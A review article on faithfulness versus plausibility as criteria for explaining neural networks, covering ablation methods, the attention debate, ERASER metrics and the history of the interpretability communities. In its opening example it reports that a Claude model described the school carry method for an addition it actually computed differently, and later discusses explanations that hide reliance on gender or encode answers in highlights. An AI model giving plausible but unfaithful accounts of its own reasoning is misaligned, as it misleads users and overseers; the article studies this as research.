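# Faithfulness and plausibility as tests of explanations in NLP explainability and mechanistic interpretability

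## The two research communities and the basic terms

Faithfulness and plausibility are two criteria for judging explanations of neural networks. An explanation here is any claim about why a network produced an output or how it performs a task. It may be a set of highlighted words, a diagram of the network's parts or a paragraph of text. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the network's actual reasoning process. These definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation can easily meet one criterion while failing the other.

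*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku runs two computations in parallel when it adds 36 and 59. One roughly estimates the sum, and the other determines only the last digit, using the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is sound and gives the right answer, so a reader who sees only the reply has no reason to doubt it, but the reply appears to be a false description of what the model did. Anthropic, which develops Claude, suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such help.

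This account of the model's internals is itself an explanation, so it could also be unfaithful. Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Some independent evidence supports the last-digit computation. The internal feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model completed the year in a journal citation, and when the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label is accurate, but the model could still carry a 1 in a part of the computation that the method missed.

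Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that a model can answer wrongly and still explain faithfully how it went wrong. More worryingly, the paper cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even though the answers were incorrect.

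### Inside a transformer

Most research on these criteria concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into the probability of each token coming next.

Researchers often compare two logits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right continuation is "Mary". The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A large positive value means that the model strongly favours "Mary" over "John". A value near zero means that it has no preference between them, even if it predicts with high confidence that a name comes next.

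Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it. An attention head moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over the positions available to it, and adds a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and applies the same nonlinear function everywhere. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

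stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all the components that have written to it, so one can ask what a single attention head contributed. But what a component writes depends on what earlier components wrote, so removing an early one changes the output of later ones.

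An activation is any value the network computes while processing an input. A model's computational graph represents its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims performs a particular task. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges. The nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or finer units such as the arithmetic features in the Claude example.

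*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a small example. A model that reads the sequence A B A B A predicts B. Some attention heads locate an earlier A, and others attend to the token that came after it. Together these heads, known as induction heads, explain most of the prediction. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model identifies the sequence as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the right places to predicting B.

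### Removing a component

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis. Researchers usually test it by ablation: they replace an activation to remove the information it carries, then observe the effect on the output. They can ablate a component of the circuit to see whether the model depends on it, or ablate everything outside the circuit to see whether the circuit can still perform the task. The second test measures circuit faithfulness. Circuits are also judged on completeness and minimality.

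*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to replace that output with something else. Three replacements are commonly used.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activations with zeros. It is the easiest method to carry out, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and it is not guaranteed to be neutral. If a component's activations are normally far from zero, setting them to zero sends an unusual signal rather than switching the component off. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some set of inputs instead. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on a different input. For the sentence about John and Mary, that input could be "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has the same grammar but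 three different names.

Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the part of a component's output that varies across the inputs. In the flower sentences, the structure stays the same and the names change, so an ablated head can still signal that a name comes next but not which one. This helps researchers study the choice of name separately from general grammar. The set of replacement inputs therefore partly determines what the experiment tests.

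Mean ablation and resampling also differ from each other. Mean ablation inserts a single average activation, while repeated resampling inserts many different activations and averages their effects. In a nonlinear network, the effect of the average activation can differ from the average of the effects, just as the square of an average generally differs from the average of the squares. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) consider resampling probably the most principled option, because every value it inserts is one that the network produces on some input.

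### How two communities came to study the same models

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, published focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks as early as 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount the history of this community. Many of its early questions came from linguistics, such as whether a network represents grammar and, if so, in which layers and neurons. Researchers often used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. Many of them had struggled to find an audience. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added an "Interpretability and Analysis" track to its main conference.

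By then, NLP researchers had learned to distrust their own methods. Without proper controls, many probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions was partly about whether an explanation must be faithful by definition. Arguments like this led researchers to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones.

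Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. The dominant technique there was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence an image classifier's output, but researchers increasingly doubted it. Chris Olah coined the term to set his own work apart. He later recalled that a senior colleague at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, had told him all interpretability was "bullshit", and he wanted a name that would persuade such people to take a second look. The name first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. The researchers tried to work out, from the weights of vision models, what individual neurons compute and how they combine.

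Researchers from the project then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the work turned from vision to language. In their first report on transformers, they compared the task to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Their approach had been new in vision, but others working on language had already been pursuing much the same goals for years.

The newcomers differed from NLP researchers more in culture than in method. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Some members of the wider AI safety community argued against publishing, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, on the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers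 and at invitation-only workshops. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know that the other community was growing, and the newcomers could easily mistake NLP researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest.

### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the word "mechanistic." In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms in a model's internal representations that lead from input to output, as the account of induction heads does. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals is mechanistic, including the use of a probe when nobody has tested whether the model uses the information the probe reads. In the narrow cultural sense, the word covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research in AI,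 especially on language models.

The narrow cultural sense classifies a paper by who wrote it rather than by its methods, which leads to strange classifications. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the community, counted activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic. He credited the technique to ROME, a paper on editing the facts stored in a language model, but placed ROME itself outside the field.

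The technical senses are still in use. Barez and colleagues, writing two years after Saphra and Wiegreffe, require mechanistic analysis both to examine a model's internals and to establish causal claims by intervention, which is close to the narrow technical sense. A plain probe does not meet that standard until someone uses the direction it has found to change the model's behaviour.

### Rediscovery and convergence

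Once the forum researchers started submitting to academic conferences, others complained that they were overlooking or repeating earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper on reading and controlling models' representations ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas remarked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Some of these complaints are easy to check. Nanda traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, but it had already appeared in two 2020 papers on neural networks. NLP researchers had been interested in sparse encodings since at least 2018, before these became popular in mechanistic interpretability in 2023.

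Despite these complaints, Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older tradition, grant that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single heads by interpreting how heads interact. They also find that mechanistic papers validate their readings of attention patterns with causal experiments more often than earlier work did, and they credit the newcomers with much of the field's present popularity. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report the newcomers' defence that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper insight into model behaviour, and they judge that the clash ended in a productive dialogue. Their account is not really independent, since they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for much of the story. They also say that AI safety was the common goal of both communities, which oversimplifies Saphra and Wiegreffe's account. In that account,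 the two communities share scientific curiosity, a sense of social responsibility and a wish for better tools, but the worry about catastrophic risk belongs mainly to the mechanistic side.

The institutions have since moved closer together. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and in 2025 the workshop based its shared task, an open competition on a common problem, on the *MIB* benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains in locating circuits. Only three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other, so the event is better evidence of goodwill among the communities' leaders than of a merged field. The survey by Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, treats the early NLP studies and work on neural networks from the 1980s and 1990s as part of one history. It also acknowledges that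 researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous tests, a problem the older community would recognise.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes mechanistic interpretability as closely tied to Anthropic and the AI safety community, though academic laboratories increasingly pursue it. It also notes a newer split within the field between an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic one that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases.

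Such differences can be hard to notice when both communities use the same words. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of "feature", which in most of machine learning means a property of the input data but in mechanistic work often means a model's internal representation of a single concept. "Faithfulness" has also passed from one community to the other, and its meaning may have changed. Miller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit as the degree to which it captures the performance of the entire model. In the same paper, in a paragraph on NLP that draws on Jacovi and Goldberg, they use the word for explanations that reflect the model's underlying reasoning process, and they then measure it by how similar the ablated model's outputs are to the full model's. Similar outputs may come from the same reasoning, but two quite different procedures can also produce the same answer, as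 with the two ways of reaching 95 in the example of Claude's reply about carrying the 1.

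## How NLP research separated faithfulness from plausibility

The two definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a short opinion piece that reports no experiments. Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how other researchers evaluated explanations and found that many did not say which of the two criteria they were testing, or confused them. For example, a system trained to imitate human explanations will probably sound convincing, but nothing in its training makes its explanations true of the model.

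Herman (2017) had already drawn this distinction in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, which contrasted descriptive explanations with persuasive ones. Herman had in mind explanations that are themselves simple models, such as a small decision tree that approximates a neural network. A descriptive explanation approximates the network as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that accuracy to suit its readers' knowledge and preferences. Herman thought both were useful, since accuracy helps transparency and a good fit with the reader helps understanding and trust, but saw a danger in evaluating explanations by users' reactions. People trust a model more when it matches their expectations, so if users hold a mistaken view, such a test can reward explanations that share the mistake. Other researchers then copy the methods that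 score best, which spreads the bias.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other source was *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), which came out of the debate over attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether the weights count as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They noted that some researchers asked only for a plausible reconstruction of the decision, as when people invent a reasonable story to justify what they have already done.

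Researchers had no agreed vocabulary for the two ideas. Some called plausibility "persuasiveness", and *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) calls it "persuasibility". Researchers often measured it by comparing explanations with words that human annotators had highlighted. Jacovi and Goldberg list fidelity, transparency, accountability, descriptive accuracy and robustness among the terms used for faithfulness. Many writers wrote "explainability" and took faithfulness for granted. These terms can differ in meaning. "Fidelity", for instance, often means only that a simplified model gives the same outputs as the original, which it could do by quite different reasoning.

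### The judge and the heat-map

In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's two examples of what can go wrong, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An absurd-looking explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

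In experiments, unfaithful explanations have hidden models' reliance on race or gender. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of over 110 explanation methods, cites examples from work on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit. In one study, researchers trained a model to put very little attention on words like "he" and "she". The model still used gender to make its predictions, but a user who looked at the attention weights would have seen no sign of bias.

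The other illustration is a fictional system that explains predictions with heat-maps, which score the importance of each input word. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A heat-map full of commas looks suspicious, so users trust the model less when it is wrong, and they perform better with the system than without it. The heat-maps help users judge whether an answer is correct, but they are all false because they contain no information about how the model reached it.

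No real system would behave quite like this, but the argument also holds in less extreme cases. If explanations tend to look even slightly better when the model is right, they will help users to some degree, whether or not they are faithful. A study that measures only how well people perform with an explanation therefore cannot establish that the explanation is faithful.

### Why human judgement is the wrong test

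Jacovi and Goldberg propose five guidelines. Researchers should state which criterion they are evaluating. They should not test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, or by using gold labels (answers that people have marked as correct). They should not accept that a model is "inherently interpretable" until someone has tested the claim. Finally, they should not infer faithfulness from how well a system's users perform, as the heat-map case illustrates.

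They exclude human judgement because, they argue, people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, since people who understood the model would not need one. But a model's developer may understand it when its users do not, and people can often check an explanation they could not have produced. Researchers can also construct cases in which they know what the model must be using. Lyu and colleagues describe such a test for models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Researchers first assign the labels at random, so that nothing in the text predicts them. They then change every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. Any model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so a heat-map that highlights "wonderful" is wrong.

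In such a test, people know what a faithful explanation would contain because of how they built the data, so they don't judge the explanation by how reasonable it looks. The test is only a sanity check, since a method that works on an artificial task may still fail on a natural one.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives a better argument for the guideline. People's existing beliefs about a task are independent of the model, so an explanation's agreement with those beliefs is not evidence of how the model works. Suppose that two models both classify "The film was great" as positive, the first because of "great" and the second because of "The". Human judges would give full marks to a method that highlighted "great" for both models, although it is wrong about the second, and a poor mark to a method that correctly highlighted "The" for the second model.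 Lyu and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks absurd, either the explanation is false or the model really does reason absurdly. Human opinion cannot establish which is true, even if some people understand some models very well.

The same argument applies to gold labels. A good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If a method scores well only when its highlights support the correct answer, it will score poorly when it accurately explains an error.

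Tests of faithfulness can still involve people. Jacovi and Goldberg include forward simulation among the existing tests, in which people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. The score depends on whether they predict correctly, not on whether they like the explanation. But plausibility can affect the result. Lyu and colleagues warn that people may fail because they cannot understand a faithful explanation, and that they find it hard to set aside their own opinion of the right answer.

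### Three assumptions behind the tests

If human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need another way to judge it. Faithfulness had no standard definition, so each group of researchers had devised its own test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rest on three assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg derive two corollaries from it:

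- A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions.
- An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it explains.

These corollaries depend on different halves of the "if and only if", and one half is much safer than the other. To reject a method for explaining two equivalent models differently, one must assume that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. Lyu and colleagues deny this, and their counterexample is simple: different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by entirely different steps, and it would be strange to demand one explanation for all of them. (The assumption also fits poorly with the completeness criterion for circuits, which concerns what a model uses as well as what it outputs.)

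Rejecting an explanation because it leads to different decisions requires only the assumption that the same reasoning produces the same predictions, which is hard to dispute. If a decision tree is supposed to describe a model exactly and the two disagree on some input, the tree must be wrong somewhere. But agreement proves much less, because the tree could reach the same answers by a different method. The school method of addition, for example, gives the same sums as Claude but isn't how Claude computes them.

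The prediction assumption is similar but applies to a single model. Under this assumption, the model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Researchers have tested methods for this by making a small change to an input that leaves the output almost the same, then checking whether the explanation changes.

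Lyu and colleagues object that a model could recognise a cat by its body shape in one picture and by its ears in a nearly identical one. They cite a 2022 study in which language models predicted the same label for sentences with similar meanings but used different reasoning. An explanation that changes between similar inputs may therefore be accurate, because the model's reasoning may change too. The test is also awkward to apply to language, because replacing a word is always perceptible, while small changes to an image's pixels can be imperceptible.

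The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Its corollary, that heat-maps can be faithful under certain circumstances, is weaker than the others. Researchers who accept the assumption test a heat-map by erasing the words with the highest scores, which should change the prediction, or those with the lowest, which should not. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are formal versions of this test. But words do not contribute independently. In "not good", the effect of "good" depends on "not", so no single score for "good" can describe its effect in every context. Erasing a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

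### The attention dispute

Researchers with different assumptions can accept an experiment's results and still disagree about what they show. The clearest case is the dispute over attention in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and were common in NLP before transformers. In the networks at issue, an attention layer gives each word a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted average of its internal representations of the words. A large weight therefore seemed to be a sign that the word was responsible for the prediction.

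Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, kept the text and the rest of a network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. In one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 positive. They found a set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Even randomly shuffling the attention weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. They concluded that explaining the prediction by pointing to "waste" would be misleading.

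Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention weights are not free-standing numbers. A trained part of the network computes them, and Jain and Wallace had bypassed it. The substitute weights therefore belonged to no model that anyone had trained. They were also easy to find. The film reviews had 179 words on average, which meant about 179 weights to adjust and a single output to preserve. On this view, a real counterexample would be a second model that makes the same predictions as the original but attends to different words on every input. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train one by minimising this quantity:

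difference between the two models' predictions − λ × difference between their attention weights

The number λ sets how strongly the training favours attention that differs from the original model's over predictions that match it. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly succeeded. On film reviews, one model trained this way performed about as well as the original (0.906 against 0.902 on F1, a standard measure of classification performance), and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. But Jain and Wallace's method, which treats every review separately, had found far more extreme alternatives, and Wiegreffe and Pinter thought these greatly exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated.

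Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, which holds that one input and one output should not have two very different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, so they would not count different attention weights as a rival explanation unless a whole model produced them. Swapping the weights on a single review is therefore strong evidence against attention as an explanation under the prediction assumption, but nearly irrelevant under the model assumption.

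The trained model does not show whether attention is faithful either. If models that make the same predictions must share their reasoning, its existence is evidence against attention as a faithful explanation. But if they can reason differently, as sorting algorithms can reach the same result by different steps, then the two models may work differently, and each set of weights might correctly describe its own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter advised caution to anyone using attention to find the one true explanation of a prediction, but saw no problem for researchers who wanted only plausible explanations.

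### Faithfulness by degrees

Researchers had mostly used the three assumptions to prove methods unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail such a test eventually, and called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. They argued that it must therefore diverge from the reasoning on some inputs, by the pigeonhole principle. If a model can reason in more ways than a type of explanation can express, at least two of those ways must get the same explanation.

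The argument proves that explanations are incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. Two different computations may both depend on the word "great", and a heat-map that highlights "great" could be true of both. Strict faithfulness is impossible only if a faithful explanation has to capture all of the reasoning in a simpler form. If the explanation doesn't have to be simpler, strict faithfulness is trivial to achieve. Lyu and colleagues observe that a copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, though useless to any reader.

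Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. In practice, an explanation needs to be faithful enough for its purpose. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or it might be reliable on only some inputs, perhaps just one. They left the field to work out how to measure degrees of faithfulness.

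The challenge was still open four years later, when Lyu and colleagues found no consistent formal definition and complained that researchers usually defined faithfulness by whatever test they ran. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also finds that the framework lacks operational detail. The paper proposes testing whether an observer who has read the explanation becomes better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. The test allows for degrees, since an explanation can improve the observer's predictions by a little or a lot. But it compares outputs, so an explanation could do well by describing a different process that happens to give similar answers.

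### Whether plausibility is worth pursuing

In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg still described plausibility as a criterion with its own uses. Soon after, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they argued that plausibility should not be a goal at all, though they also showed that faithfulness alone is not enough.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a model with two parts. A selector picks out some words of the text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector could encode the answer in its selection, for instance by choosing words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another. The words would then explain nothing to a reader, even though they were the predictor's only input. To test whether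 this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it scored 69 for one model and 54 for another, where chance was 50. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors used the positions, only that the information was there.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't think requiring plausible highlights is the remedy, even though coded ones usually look odd. In one of their invented examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. But its selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving such a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The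 more plausible highlight makes the explanation worse because it makes a prejudice look like an innocent misreading.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people consult an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. They consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a system designed to persuade people works against their interests whenever the model is wrong. Once readers understand the model's steps, they can judge for themselves whether those steps were sensible.

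Jacovi and Goldberg propose instead that an explanation should be faithful and should also mean what its readers take it to mean. In their version of the two-part model, the predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then picks words that lead the predictor to the same decision when it sees only those words. The highlight is now meant as evidence for the decision rather than its whole basis. This makes the coded highlights harmless, because the decision comes first. But it might not expose the problem with "Iran", because the selector may still choose "disappointed" if that word alone is enough for a negative classification. They acknowledge that such a highlight need not include everything the model used.

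Many researchers still regard plausibility as desirable or even essential. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility a necessary condition for every purpose of explainable AI. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which presents a rubric for rating explanations, keeps plausibility as a criterion but acknowledges Jacovi and Goldberg's concern that it might encourage deception.

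End users in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cared more about being able to understand and use an explanation than about its technical fidelity, and they found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct. One said that transparency is irrelevant to people who do not understand the concepts involved. This is a real objection to the view that only faithfulness matters. But an AI expert in the same study warned that in critical medical applications a false explanation might be deadlier than an unintelligible one. Users' preferences are also weak evidence of what serves them, because users usually cannot tell when a clear explanation is false.

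Part of the disagreement is about what "plausibility" means. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* treats readability as a separate quality, but later writers often combine the two. Lyu and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that is understandable and convincing to its audience, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, defines plausibility as alignment with human expectations. An explanation must be understandable to be useful, but that does not mean it should match what people expect. A developer looking for faults in a model learns most from an explanation that is easy to understand but implausible, such as a heat-map showing that a sentiment classifier depends on the word "the".

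The need for faithfulness also depends on the use. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) contrasts a doctor using a clinical decision-support system with a student getting help with a maths problem. If the system's recommendation differs from the doctor's judgment, the doctor needs to know which factors the system actually used, however strange they look. The student mainly needs a method that works, and a faithful account of the model's arithmetic might only confuse them.

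Even where faithfulness is essential, an explanation may have to be simplified before anyone can use it. Herman had already suggested making simplification a separate step. Researchers would first fit the most accurate decision tree they can, perhaps 40 levels deep, and measure, without human judgment, how closely it matches the model. They would then cut the tree to 10 levels so that a person can follow it, and could measure the match again to see how much accuracy was lost.

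## How NLP research measures the two criteria

Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to measure degrees of faithfulness. The most popular method comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the parts of a text that support the right answer. The tasks include classifying film reviews, checking claims against source documents and working out from a medical paper whether a treatment had a significant effect. A system has to return an answer and a rationale. *ERASER* measures the rationale's plausibility by comparing it with the human markings, and its faithfulness by erasing words from the text.

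### Overlap with human rationales

DeYoung and colleagues accept partial matches between human and system highlights, since one extra word rarely changes the meaning of a highlight. They divide the number of words that the two highlights share by the number that appear in either, and count anything above 0.5 as a match. If people marked "a superb second half" and the system marked "superb second half", the result is 3/4. A second measure compares individual words, combining the share of the system's words that people also marked (precision) with the share of people's words that the system found (recall). For explanation methods that score every word instead of selecting a few, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how consistently the words people marked rank above the rest.

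These measures depend on the quality of the human markings. Average agreement between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the six datasets with agreement figures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some datasets, annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the answer but not all of it, so a system could score lower for finding a valid phrase that the annotator had skipped. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive markings for some of the texts to reduce this problem. Overlap is also an indirect measure of plausibility, because it doesn't involve asking readers whether the highlighted words convince them.

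### Erasing words

The two measures of faithfulness work without human markings. Let m be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. Then:

sufficiency = m(full text) − m(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without the rationale)

Confusingly, a good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the score measures how much confidence the model loses when it is given only the rationale. A good rationale should also have a high comprehensiveness score, which measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed. Either score can be negative if erasing words makes the model more confident. Both scores use the class the model predicted, even if it was wrong, so an accurate explanation of a mistake can score well.

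Here is an invented example. A model reads "The first hour drags, but the ending is superb" and classes it as positive with a probability of 0.90. People mark "superb" as the reason. Two methods offer different explanations:

| Explanation | Probability when kept alone | Probability when removed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
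| A: "superb" | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.04 | full |
| B: "but" | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.38 | none |

Deleting "superb" hardly changes the model's prediction, while deleting "but" leaves it almost evenly split between positive and negative. B is therefore the more faithful explanation by both measures, even though it looks odd. Perhaps favourable reviews in the training data often admitted a fault before praising the film, and the model learned to associate "but" with a positive review. A developer who checked only the overlap with human markings would choose A and miss the model's reliance on "but".

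When a method scores every word, researchers must decide how many words to erase. In the simplest version, DeYoung and colleagues take as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, so human judgement still sets the length of the rationale. In another version, they erase the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the drops. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

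DeYoung and colleagues exempted models that first select words and then classify the text from those words alone from these tests. They considered such models faithful by construction, so they reported only the overlap with human markings. Soon afterwards, Jacovi and Goldberg described selectors that could pass a coded answer to the predictor, which is a good reason to doubt that exemption.

### The objection to erased text

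In the example, the probability of 0.88 for explanation B comes from showing the model the single word "but". That input is unlike the whole reviews the model was trained on, so the model's confidence may be a poor guide to how it processes a real review. Comprehensiveness has the same weakness, since the probability may drop because removing a word damaged the sentence, not because the word was important. Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data in this way out of distribution.

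Lyu and colleagues cite evidence of this problem from computer vision. Hooker and colleagues (2019) used explanation methods to rank the parts of each image, deleted the top-ranked parts from both the training and test images, and retrained the classifier. It still reached decent accuracy with 90 per cent of the input removed. The accuracy drops that earlier tests found without retraining may therefore have come more from the altered images being unlike the training images than from the loss of important features.

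Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this objection needed a stronger argument. For a single trained model, they point out, replacing the words clearly caused the drop in confidence, and a model that had learned to handle erased text would be a different model. Their own complaint is that people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, a network's output depends heavily on factors such as its random starting weights and training settings.

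One thought experiment involves a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and compares the model's predictions before and after. Every importance score therefore depends on the model's output for the mask token, which was not in the training data, so the model never learned what to predict for it. This argument implies that text with words erased need not look natural to people, as long as the model has learned how to handle it.

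### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to erase words less disruptively. Hase and colleagues compared five techniques: deleting words, replacing them with a mask token, setting their vectors to zero, blocking the model's attention to them, and averaging the model's predictions over likely substitutes. They removed random words and treated the model's remaining accuracy as a sign of how familiar the damaged text was to it. Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. Accuracy with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points lower than with mask tokens, and averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points behind the best technique. Accuracy is only a rough guide to familiarity, though, because a fluent substitute can lower it by reversing the meaning of a review, even when the text still looks normal.

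A faithfulness score thus depends partly on how the researcher removes words. *ICE* (2026) finds the same dependence in more recent tests, including some in six languages other than English. It advises researchers to use at least two ways of removing words, compare the results with random explanations, and treat any disagreement as real uncertainty about the explanation. Following this sensible advice would reveal the uncertainty but not reduce it.

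Retraining a model on erased inputs, as Hooker and colleagues did, makes such inputs familiar to it, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that if the retrained model still does well, the explanation may have picked either unimportant words or important ones whose information the rest of the text repeats. For instance, if someone deleted "but" from every review, the retrained model could learn to use "superb" instead.

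Hase and colleagues instead changed how the original model was trained. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with between 50 and 95 per cent of its words erased at random. The resulting models lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average and were up to 22.9 points more accurate on erased text. The choice of erasure technique then made almost no difference. But comprehensiveness scores fell, by as much as 24.16 points out of 100 for explanations found by random search. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models' high scores had been easy to obtain, because strange inputs readily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. The scores may also have fallen partly because training on erased text taught the models to rely on more words, so that removing a few mattered less.

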